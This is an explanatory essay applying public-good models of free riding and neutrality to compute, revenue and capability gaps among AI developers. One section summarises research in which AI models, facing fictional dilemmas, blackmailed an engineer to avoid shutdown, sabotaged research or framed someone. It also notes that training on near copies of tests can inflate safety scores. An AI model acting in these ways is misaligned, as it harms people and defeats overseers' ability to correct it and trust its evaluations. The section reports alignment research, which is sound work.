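# Inequality and public-good models applied to the gaps among AI developers

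## How public-good models treat rich and poor contributors

Public-good models describe how separate parties, each with limited resources, contribute to something that benefits all of them. Economists have used them to study charitable giving, military alliances, environmental problems that cross borders, household spending and open-source software. Much of this literature concerns how much rich and poor parties each give, and whether moving wealth between them changes what the group as a whole receives.

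The companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) differ widely in computing power, revenue, staff and the capability of their systems. Each spends something on safety, such as research into making AI systems behave as intended, or safeguards against misuse. Part of that spending protects only the developer's own customers, and part also protects rivals and the public. Public-good models offer a way to work out how much shared protection developers will supply when each decides for itself, and how that amount changes as the wealth gap grows between a leader (here, the wealthier developer) and a laggard (the poorer one).

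### Public goods and free riding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, the source of the examples here, gives the usual definition of a public good as one that is both non-rivalrous and non-excludable. A good is non-rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Music is non-rivalrous because one listener's enjoyment of a symphony takes nothing from another's, while rice is rivalrous because nobody else can eat what one person has eaten. A good is non-excludable if people cannot be kept from using it. Land is excludable because its owner can fence it off, but a resident who pays for a streetlight cannot stop the neighbours from walking in its light. Economists often call a good that has both properties in full a "pure" public good.

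A published safety method is close to a pure public good, because any developer can use it and one developer's use leaves no less for others. A method kept secret is still non-rivalrous, but it is not a public good because its inventor can exclude others.

A party can benefit from a public good without contributing to it, so each party has some reason to let the others contribute. Free riding means contributing less because others already contribute. A free rider may still contribute something, and a party that values the good highly may still free ride to some extent.

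Economists predict how far free riding will go by looking for a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice. The concept suits parties that have no binding agreement.

### The voluntary contribution game

The standard model is a game from Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). Each party has some wealth, w, and divides it between private use, x, and a contribution to the public good, g. The level of the public good, G, is the sum of all contributions, and every party enjoys all of it. Each party cares about its own x and about G, and chooses its g taking the others' contributions as given. The game has exactly one Nash equilibrium under weak assumptions, mainly that a party with more to spend would want more of both x and G.

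Take two developers with 24 units of wealth between them, and suppose that each has a payoff of x times G. A developer with this payoff wants a balance, because private success is worth nothing to it without safety and safety is worth nothing without private success. Now let one developer move a small amount from private use to safety. It loses that amount multiplied by G, and gains that amount multiplied by x. The move therefore pays as long as x is larger than G, and the developer stops when the two are equal. Its private use is w − g, and G is its own g plus the other developer's g. Setting these equal gives its best reply:

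g = (w − other's g) / 2

The formula contains the free riding. For every unit that the other developer adds, this one withdraws half a unit.

If each developer has 12 units, each contributes 4, since (12 − 4)/2 = 4. G is then 8, and each developer keeps 8 units for private use and gets a payoff of 8 × 8 = 64. If each contributed 6, G would be 12 and each payoff would rise to 6 × 12 = 72. But neither will contribute 6 on its own, because each developer counts only its own benefit from an extra unit of safety.

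The efficient level of G takes into account the benefit to both developers. An extra unit of G is worth x to each developer, so together they should add to G until their private uses sum to G. With 24 units to divide, that means 12 for G and 12 for private use. The efficient level stays at 12 however the wealth is divided between the developers, so it is a convenient standard of comparison.

### Neutrality, and the point at which the laggard stops giving

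Suppose that 2 units of wealth pass from one developer to the other, so that an equal split becomes 14:10. G remains 8, because the richer developer raises its contribution by 2 units, to 6, and the poorer one cuts its contribution by 2 units, to 2. Each still keeps 8 units for private use and has a payoff of 64, so the transfer changes only how much each developer contributes.

Economists call this result neutrality. Warr's *The private provision of a public good is independent of the distribution of income* (1983) proved it first, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian generalised it. Cornes and Hartley's *Aggregative Public Good Games* (2003) gives a short proof, which the example illustrates. Each developer that contributes keeps an amount for private use that depends only on G, and in this example that amount equals G. The contributors' total wealth must equal their total private use plus G.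 With two contributors, 24 = G + G + G, so G is 8. Individual wealth does not appear in the equation, so G can depend only on the contributors' total wealth.

One odd consequence of neutrality is that contributors do not mind which of them receives new wealth. If wealth is split 14:10 and the leader gains 3 more units, G rises to 9 and both developers have a payoff of 81. The outcome is the same if the laggard gains them instead. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the later literature, trace this to the result that contributors with the same preferences end up with equal private use and equal payoffs, whatever their wealth.

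The model also implies that public spending on safety can displace private spending one for one. Suppose a regulator taxes each developer 2 units at the 12:12 split and spends the 4 units on safety. Each developer then has 10 units and contributes 2 instead of 4, so G is still 8. This holds only if the taxed developers already contribute and continue to do so after the tax.

The same limit applies to transfers. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Ley 1996) shows with diagrams that a transfer is neutral as long as no party loses more wealth than it was contributing. At 12:12 each developer contributes 4, so a transfer of up to 4 units changes neither G, which stays at 8, nor the amount each developer keeps for private use. A transfer of exactly 4 makes the split 16:8, and the leader then contributes 8 and the laggard nothing. Cornes and Hartley call the level of G at which a party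 stops giving its dropout value. With a payoff of x times G, a developer's dropout value equals its own wealth, so it contributes nothing once others supply at least that much safety.

Neutrality ends beyond 16:8 because the laggard has no contribution left to cut. At 18:6 the leader acts as if it were alone, contributing 9 and keeping 9, so the wider gap raises G from 8 to 9. A transfer from the leader to the laggard that moved the split from 18:6 to 14:10 would lower G back to 8. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, include among the findings that startled economists in 1986 that making incomes more equal may reduce what people voluntarily provide. Bardhan et al. (2007) reach a related result for inputs shared by farmers, where moving wealth from poor non-contributors to rich contributors also raises the amount of the public good.

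It is less clear whether the wider gap is an improvement. At every split from 12:12 to 16:8, the leader and the laggard each get a payoff of 64. At 18:6 the leader gets 81 and the laggard 54, so the total rises from 128 to 135 but the laggard is worse off. As Ley points out, someone who adds up payoffs will favour some inequality, but someone who judges a society by its worst-off member never will. The case for inequality also disappears if private use and the public good cannot substitute for each other at all.

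With more parties, even the poor can gain from a wider gap. Faias and colleagues describe a result of the economists Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler, in which non-contributors each give a little wealth to a contributor and all of them end up better off. When the payoff is x times G, this requires at least four developers. Suppose the leader has 18 units and three laggards have 8 each. Only the leader contributes, G is 9, and each laggard's payoff is 72. If each laggard gives the leader 1 unit, the leader has 21 and contributes 10.5, which raises each laggard's payoff to 7 times 10.5, or 73.5. No laggard would make the gift alone. A laggard that gives ends up better off only if the other two also give, so the arrangement needs some form of collective action.

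The number of contributors matters as well as the gap between them. In the example, G equals the contributors' total wealth divided by one more than their number. Two contributors with 24 units between them supply 8, but ten with the same total would supply only about 2.2, while the efficient level would remain 12. Cornes and Hartley derive the general form of this effect, in which each extra unit of wealth adds less to G as the number of contributors grows. This dilution also helps explain why G rose at 18:6, where the number of contributors fell from two to one.

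The outcome is still inefficient when the leader provides the good alone, since it supplies 9 units and the efficient level is 12. The laggard contributes nothing in equilibrium, but it could still contribute under an agreement. At 18:6, if the laggard contributed 1 unit and the leader 11, G would be 12, and the agreement would raise the laggard's payoff from 54 to 60 and the leader's from 81 to 84.

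### When the level is not the sum

So far, G has been the total of the developers' contributions to safety, with every unit counting equally. Economists call this a summation good. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods do not add up this way and described two alternatives.

In a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. Hirshleifer compares this to a chain for which each person makes one link, so any one of them can limit the strength of the whole chain. Safeguards against the leak of a dangerous capability are a weakest-link good if the capability will leak through whichever developer guards it worst. In a best-shot good, the largest contribution sets the level and smaller ones add nothing. Such goods tend to arise when there is a single prize of great importance to the community and any one party's effort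 might secure it. Fixing a critical flaw in widely used software is close to a best-shot good, because only one competent team needs to find and fix it.

The table gives the equilibrium level of G for the same two developers under each rule, and the last row gives the efficient level. The weakest-link column shows the highest equilibrium, for a reason explained below.

| Wealth of the two developers | Summation (G is the sum) | Weakest-link (G is the smallest contribution) | Best-shot (G is the largest contribution) |
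|---|---|---|---|
| 12:12 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 14:10 | 8 | 5 | 7 or 5 |
| 16:8 | 8 | 4 | 8 or 4 |
| 18:6 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Efficient level | 12 | 6 | 12 |

The summation column is flat until the laggard stops giving at 16:8, and then it rises.

Under the weakest-link rule, G falls steadily as the gap widens. A developer that contributes more than the other wastes the excess, so in equilibrium the two contributions match. Each developer is willing to match the other up to half of its own wealth, because (w − g)g is largest when g = w/2. The laggard reaches its limit first. At 18:6, the laggard contributes no more than 3, so the leader also contributes 3, although it would be willing to match up to 9.

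Any lower matched level is also an equilibrium. If each developer expects the other to contribute 1, each contributes 1, and if each expects nothing, each contributes nothing and both payoffs are zero. But both prefer the highest of these levels, which is a reason to expect it if they can talk to each other. Neutrality fails completely here because each unit of wealth the laggard loses lowers safety by half a unit for both developers, so a leader may even gain by giving some of its wealth to the laggard.

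The best-shot rule has the opposite difficulty, because only one developer should provide and each would rather it were the other. When wealth is split 12:12, one developer contributes half its wealth, so G is 6. The provider has a payoff of 36 and the free rider has 72, but the model doesn't determine which developer provides. At 14:10 there are again two equilibria. G is 7 if the leader provides and 5 if the laggard does. In the second case, the leader is content to hold back because it keeps all 14 units and has a payoff of 70.

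At 18:6 the laggard could supply only 3. If the leader relied on that, its payoff would be 18 times 3, or 54, but it gets 81 by contributing 9 itself. The leader therefore contributes regardless of what the laggard does, which leaves a single equilibrium with G at 9. Once the leader is more than twice as rich as the laggard, the leader, which can provide more, is always the one that provides. At exactly 16:8 it is indifferent between supplying 8 itself and relying on the laggard's 4, so the table shows both figures.

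Hirshleifer compared the rules by how far provision falls short of the efficient level, and found the shortfall smallest under the weakest-link rule, larger under summation and largest under best-shot. The row for equal wealth shows the same order. The weakest-link level of 6 is fully efficient, since raising it by one unit costs two units of wealth, one from each developer. The summation level is two thirds of the efficient one, and the best-shot level is half. In the row for 18:6, the weakest-link good has the largest shortfall, at half its efficient level, while the other two are at three quarters. A ranking of the rules worked out for equally wealthy parties can therefore mislead when their wealth differs.

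Hirshleifer's ordering has some experimental support. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had participants contribute one after another under all three rules. They report strong agreement with the theory, which implies the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods. They also note that people in general free ride far less than the traditional theory implies. It is therefore safer to use the levels in the table to judge whether a wider gap raises or lowers G than to forecast amounts.

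### Goods that also benefit their provider

In the models above, a developer contributes only for its own share of the common benefit. Often it also has a private reason to contribute. A developer that learns how to make its systems follow instructions more reliably helps everyone who can read its research, and also has a better product to sell. Economists call such cases impure public goods, meaning that the same spending produces one benefit for everyone and another for the spender alone. Cornes and Sandler developed the standard treatment of them.

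The private benefit weakens free riding, because another party's contribution is no longer a perfect substitute for one's own, and it also means that neutrality no longer holds. *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni, 1990) studied charitable donors who enjoy the act of giving as well as its results. The pure model, which leaves out that enjoyment, predicts that it doesn't matter who holds the wealth and that government spending completely displaces private gifts. The paper argues that these extreme predictions result from the omission. Faias and colleagues report that, in the same line of work, a transfer raises the total if and only if the recipient is the more altruistic party, meaning the one that cares relatively more about the common good and less about its own act of giving. For an AI developer, the private benefit would be revenue or reputation rather than a warm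 feeling, but it would have the same role in the model.

### What the models assume about wealth, preferences and goods

In the contribution game, wealth that a party keeps for private use does not harm the others. The 8 units that each developer keeps at 12:12 only give it some enjoyment. Among AI developers this is doubtful, since spending on larger training runs or better products can take customers and standing from a rival. A developer that spends a unit on safety then has one less unit to compete with, and its rival gets part of the benefit. Race models, in which developers divide their resources between speed and safety, start from this conflict. The conflict also undermines the conclusion that contributors do not care which of them grows richer.

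The example also assumes that the two developers have the same preferences, but neutrality does not require this. Warr's proof covers parties that care about the public good to different degrees, and a modified example shows the same result. One developer, the careful one, keeps a payoff of x times G. The other's payoff becomes x squared times G, so it gives more weight to private use and contributes only until its private use falls to twice G. If both contribute, G is 6 whether the careful developer has 10 of the 24 units or 11.

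But differences in preference change who contributes, and when only one developer contributes, the outcome depends heavily on how careful that developer is. With a split of 18:6, the summation good reaches 9 if the careful developer is the leader and 6 if it is the laggard. A measure of the gap alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

The most basic simplification is that there is only one public good. Safety work comes in several kinds, and developers may disagree about which matters most. Warr noted that his proof does not extend directly to two or more public goods. Cornes and Itaya (2004), in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, found that voluntary contributors generally provide too little in total and also the wrong mix. Moving money between the public goods, with suitable compensation, could make everyone better off without increasing total spending on them.

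Their worked example has two parties and two public goods, X and Y. Both parties value both goods, but one gives X twice the weight of Y and the other gives Y twice the weight of X. If total wealth is scaled up to 24 and split equally, each party spends 8 of its 12 units on the good it prefers and nothing on the other, so X and Y each receive 8. Total spending on the two goods is too low, but the mix is right. If the party that prefers X becomes the leader, with 16 units to the other's 8, each still spends two thirds of its wealth on its preferred good, so X rises to about 10.7 and Y falls to about 5.3. Total spending on public goods stays at 16, but more of it goes to the good the leader prefers.

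At that point the two parties together value one more unit of X at 1.25 units of private use and one more unit of Y at 2. Providing either takes only 1 unit of private use, so there is too little of each good, and because the two values differ, the mix is also wrong. In this example, only an equal split of wealth produces the right mix, apart from the extreme cases in which one party owns everything.

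Neutrality returns once the split passes 16:8, because Y is then so scarce that the leader begins contributing to it alongside the laggard. With both parties contributing to Y, a further transfer of wealth changes only how much each contributes, and X and Y remain at 10.7 and 5.3 until the laggard is down to about 2.7 units. Cornes and Itaya show that one shared good is enough for neutrality. In larger groups, the parties can be linked indirectly. If one party contributes to X, another to both X and Y, and a third to Y alone, wealth can pass from the first to the third without changing either total, as long as the second keeps contributing to both. Such links may be rare. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* lecture notes argue that, with many people and several public goods, most people will contribute to only one, since someone with a small budget gains most by spending it on the good they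 value most.

Even when neutrality returns, the mix of spending on X and Y remains inefficient. In the range where both parties pay for Y, moving a little spending from X to Y would barely hurt the leader and would help the laggard appreciably. The laggard could therefore compensate the leader from its private wealth and still be better off, but the contribution game does not include such payments.

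## What counts as wealth: compute, revenue, talent and capability in 2026

The contribution game gives each developer an amount of wealth, w, but does not specify what it consists of. For an AI developer, it could be computing power (compute), money, skilled staff, the capability of its models or its lead over rivals. The choice matters because developers rank differently on each of these. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had more compute than Anthropic, which makes Claude, but by late 2026 Anthropic had higher revenue.

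### Four tests

A resource can serve as w if it has these properties, which follow from how the game uses wealth:

- Its owner can spend it either on safety or on private advantage.
- Spending uses it up, so a unit that goes to safety is gone from private use.
- One developer can transfer it to another. A resource that fails only this test can still serve as w, but neutrality and the other results about transfers no longer apply to it.
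- Having more of it changes what its owner chooses. In the game, a richer developer wants more of both private use and safety.

| Resource | Safety or advantage? | Used up? | Transferable? | Changes choices? | Role in the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes | Yes | Yes, by rental | Yes | Wealth |
| Money | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wealth, one step removed |
| Staff time | Mostly | Yes | Only if staff agree | Yes | Wealth that is hard to move |
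| Capability | Yes | No | Others can copy it | Yes | Productivity |
| Lead time | Yes | Yes | Not to a chosen rival | Probably | A reserve to spend once |

### Compute and money

Of the four, compute best fits the idea of wealth. The same chips can train a larger model, answer customers' questions or test a model for dangerous behaviour, but an hour spent on one of these can't be spent on the others. The chips can be used again afterwards, so compute is more like an income of chip-hours than a stock of savings. Rivals can also trade it. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry.

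There is some sign that developers divide their compute differently when they have more of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, and that OpenAI split it about evenly between research and serving customers, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Customer demand may explain that shift just as well as wealth does, and the figures do not separate safety research from other research.

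A developer may control only some of the compute that runs its models. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to these models, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may be unable to redirect that capacity to research. A laboratory also can't use every chip its parent company owns. Google rents out much of its compute or gives it to other parts of the business, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains, so Google DeepMind's compute wealth is well below Google's. These limits matter because chip ownership is concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

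Money passes all four tests too, and it is easier to transfer. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over a decade to computing capacity from Amazon. Deals like this are also a reason not to add a developer's money to its compute, because the money pays for the compute and the sum would count the same wealth twice.

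Whichever is scarcer, money or compute, is the better measure of wealth, and in late 2026 that was probably compute. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Yet its costs that quarter included $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. Such compute costs significantly more than the multi-year kind, according to the company's share-listing filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A company with that much money would be unlikely to pay this premium if it could get enough chips sooner by other means. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) also concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth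 in compute.

For a decision about the next few months, a developer's budget is its available chip-hours. Over several years, money matters more because it buys future chips. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. These contracts determine how Anthropic will spend the money, but it can still decide what to use the chips for.

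Revenue is an imperfect measure of how much a developer can spend. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) describes how OpenAI's sales and losses grew together. A developer that loses money but has willing investors can spend more on safety than a profitable one that nobody will finance.

### Skilled staff

A researcher's working hours are a resource that gets used up, and most researchers could work on either safety or products, though specialists move between them less easily. But an employer can't transfer its staff to a rival as it could transfer money, because people decide for themselves where to work. A developer can only bid for them, and the price is high. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts Anthropic's personnel cost above $100,000 per employee per month.

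Anthropic spends less on staff than on compute. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of the year, or about $1.6 billion a quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Compute and infrastructure took 48% of its revenue in the second quarter, or about $5.5 billion, and 58% in the third, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026).

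Comparisons of staff numbers between companies are unreliable. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* placed OpenAI and Anthropic well behind Google DeepMind in 2025. But Epoch AI's *AI companies* notes that OpenAI's total includes many support workers whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. Developers also differ in which work they outsource.

### Capability as productivity

Unlike wealth that is spent, a model's capability is not used up. A developer that runs its best model on a safety problem uses compute, but the model stays as capable as before. A rival can also gain capability by training its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique known as distillation. The owner of the stronger model then loses its advantage but keeps all of its capability.

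Capability is better modeled as productivity than as wealth, because it changes how much safety a unit of compute produces. In the same number of chip-hours, a stronger model can write more of the code for a safety experiment or check more of another model's work. Suppose a capability leader and a laggard have 12 units of wealth each, and each unit spent on safety adds 1.5 to G for the leader and 1 for the laggard. If each developer's payoff is its private use, x, times G, the leader contributes until G equals 1.5 times its private use, while the laggard still stops when G equals its own. The leader contributes about 5.3 units, which produce 8 units of safety, and the laggard contributes 2. G is 10, compared with 8 when both were equally productive.

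The laggard cuts its contribution from 4 to 2, and its payoff rises from 64 to 100, while the leader's payoff rises only to 67. If the better model also makes the leader's private spending 1.5 times as valuable, both payoffs are 100. The contributions stay the same, because a constant multiplier does not change which choice is best.

Neutrality fails in this version of the game. Moving 1 unit of wealth from the laggard to the leader raises G to about 10.2, because the unit produces more safety when the leader spends it. An analyst who treated capability as extra wealth would miss this effect.

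Wealth can turn into capability over time. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, argues that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that this loop will tighten as models do more of the research. If so, developers with more compute today will later be more productive too.

### Lead time

Lead time is how long ago the leader first reached the capability that the laggard has now. A developer with a four-month lead could use three months of it to test a new model before release, and would then have one month left. It would regain those three months only by pulling ahead again, whereas it has new compute time to use every month.

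Lead time is hard to transfer, because a leader that waits gives the time to every rival at once. It is also purely relative. If every developer's research advanced by a month, nobody's lead would grow, so lead times do not add up to a total that developers could divide between safety and private use. Lead time is therefore unsuitable as the wealth variable w, though a race model can include it as something the leader may give up.

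People disagree about whether a longer lead makes a developer more careful. Anthropic argues that a close race would put developers under more pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and that policy could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, though it competes with the Chinese developers that such a policy would hold back. But a long lead could also tempt a developer to extend it.

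### How the developers compare

Epoch AI's estimates of compute in use allow the widest comparison. They convert each developer's chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. The last column applies the contribution game from the previous section to the median estimates, with a payoff of x times G and equal productivity.

| Developer | Compute, December 2025 (thousands of H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Contribution in the game |
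|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 614 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 454 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 61 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 0 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 0 |

With three contributors, G is a quarter of their total compute, or 1,129. Meta's and SpaceXAI's laboratories each have less than that, so neither contributes. Anthropic has barely enough to contribute, and would give nothing if its true figure were below about 1,109, which the interval allows. In the game, a moderate gap in compute can become a very large gap in contributions. OpenAI has about one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic but contributes ten times as much. These amounts are not forecasts of safety spending.

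The five developers are all American, and the available compute figures for China cover the country as a whole. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the AI compute delivered worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

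The gap in capability is much smaller than the gap in compute. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead. If compute alone determined capability, and the leader's compute tripled every year, a sevenfold gap in compute would correspond to a lag of about 21 months. National totals are only a rough guide to what individual developers have, but the difference between the two lags is large. Anthropic attributes the smaller lag to talented staff, distillation and gaps in American export controls.

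Epoch AI also tracks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single score. In June, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed models on this index since January, with an average gap of 8 points. In October, the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months, and the best open-weight model came from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The two figures measure different abilities, so they do not show that the lag grew. They may also overstate how far behind Chinese developers are, because some now keep their best models closed.

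The compute gap between the United States and China appears to be widening. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

### OpenAI and Anthropic: two measures, two leaders

Anthropic leads in revenue, with $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 to OpenAI's $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI led with about $3.5 billion, judging by its almost threefold growth since then, while Anthropic had earned $1.4 billion. Every other company that mainly develops AI models had revenue below $1 billion a year at the latest count, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

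Accounting explains part of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI. When customers buy access through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full price, as You and Bye point out, while OpenAI books only its share, which was 20% before 2026. Booking these sales at 20% would put Anthropic behind OpenAI only if they made up at least a little over half of Anthropic's revenue.

OpenAI leads in compute, though Anthropic is catching up. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. It committed to spending about $50 billion for 2026, while Anthropic's third-quarter spending comes to almost $40 billion a year. These figures probably overstate Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's,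 because Anthropic's short-term contracts bought it fewer chips per dollar.

Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic held the capability record in early November 2026, when its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Revenue and compute put different developers in the lead, but this matters little for a summation good. If combined wealth is scaled to 24 units, the split is about 15.1 to 8.9 in Anthropic's favour by revenue and 14.3 to 9.7 in OpenAI's by compute. Two developers with the same preferences would both contribute at either split, so G is 8 in both cases and the measure affects only which developer contributes more. For a weakest-link good, the smaller developer's wealth sets the limit, so the highest equilibrium would be about 4.5 by revenue and 4.9 by compute.

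### Absolute gaps, ratios and time lags

Whether the revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is widening depends on whether it is measured in dollars or as a ratio. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's lead grew from about $5 billion to $7 billion. Both companies' revenue grew by nearly half, so the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's stayed at about 1.7.

The measures can move in opposite directions. In the example below, the leader starts with 10 units of compute and triples them every year, while the laggard starts with 5 and quadruples them. The growth rates come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending, but the starting amounts are invented.

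| | Leader | Laggard | Absolute gap | Ratio | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 7.6 months |
| After one year | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1.5 | 4.4 months |
| After two years | 90 | 80 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.3 months |

In the first year the absolute gap doubles while the ratio and the time lag fall. During the third year the laggard overtakes the leader.

A time lag can also shrink while the ratio grows, because the lag depends on how fast the leader is advancing. A leader with twice the laggard's compute is 12 months ahead if its compute doubles every year. A leader with three times the laggard's compute is only about 9.5 months ahead if its compute quadruples every year. The lag in capability scores also depends on the leader's speed, though the gap is better measured in points, since ratios mean little when the index has no natural zero. An 8-point gap is a four-month lag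 if the best models gain 2 points a month, and a two-month lag if they gain 4. A lag may therefore shorten because the leader has sped up, even if the laggard is no closer in capability.

The contribution game takes amounts of wealth as inputs, not time lags. When the payoff is x times G, the ratio between two developers' wealth determines whether both contribute, and their total wealth determines how much safety they supply. At the start of the example the ratio is exactly 2, so the leader contributes 5 units and the laggard contributes nothing. After a year the leader contributes 13.3 and the laggard 3.3, even though the absolute gap in wealth has doubled.

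Absolute size matters more if developers have fixed costs. Suppose each must spend 4 units to stay in business before dividing the rest. With wealth of 12 and 8, the laggard contributes nothing. With 120 and 80, the ratio is the same, but the laggard contributes 12 because the fixed cost takes up a much smaller share of its budget.

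## Alignment research that is published and also improves the product

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems act as their developers intend. It is an impure public good because developers publish part of it and it has commercial value. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that the same techniques often make a system safer and more useful.

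In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and elsewhere ask whether the idea of a public good helps with the challenges of advanced AI (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025). Whether alignment research is a public good depends largely on whether the term refers to the published finding, its use in the developer's own products, or the staff and compute that another developer needs to apply it. A research project at Anthropic involves all three.

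### Teaching Claude Why

In 2025 Anthropic reported tests that put AI models from several companies in fictional ethical dilemmas. Some of the models took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and changed its training. The researchers concluded that the safety training of the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas in the tests a model acted on its own with software tools. In this unfamiliar setting, the models probably fell back on patterns from their earlier training on general text, which includes many stories about badly behaved AI.

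Most of the experiments gave extra training to older, smaller models. One of these, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22% of cases on average across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

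The researchers then tried examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. These worked as well with 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) as the earlier examples had with 85 million. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. That result matters because training on near copies of a test can improve the score without correcting the underlying fault. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such near copies, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

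The quality of the advice mattered. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later training with rewards.

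Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with these methods, scored 0% on the original tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that the tests cover a limited set of situations and that the methods may work less well on more capable models.

### What a laggard gains from the research

The published finding that explaining reasons works better than showing good behaviour alone is close to a pure public good, because any developer can read it. The paper also describes how to produce the advice data and can save rivals from repeating failed experiments.

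The improvement in Anthropic's own models is a private benefit. Anthropic has used the techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and customers who give an AI agent access to their email have an obvious reason to prefer one that does not blackmail people. Anthropic also had this benefit before its rivals, because it used the techniques before publishing them.

A laggard in staff and compute has to do more work before the finding makes its models safer. The advice data is small, but the researchers tried many versions before finding one that worked so well. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that they developed the methods around Anthropic's own training systems, tests and constitution, so other developers' models may respond differently. A laggard would probably need its own statement of principles, examples that fit it, and tests that differ enough from the training data to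 show whether behaviour has really improved.

AI may be reducing these costs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on a safety research problem for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. In a later project, Anthropic had Claude train models, without human help, to do better on public tests for failures such as deception. A laggard that can rent a capable model may therefore need fewer specialists. It would still have to judge whether the results are real, and Anthropic says measuring the success of alignment research is enormously challenging.

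### The contribution game with a private benefit

The contribution game can represent the private benefit if each unit a developer contributes counts twice for itself and once for its rival. The developer's safety is then twice its own g plus the other developer's g, and its payoff is x times that amount.

By the same reasoning as in the pure game, the developer now stops when the safety it enjoys equals twice its private use, which gives this best reply:

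g = w/2 − (other's g)/4

Free riding is weaker than before. For every unit the other developer adds, this one cuts its own contribution by a quarter of a unit instead of half.

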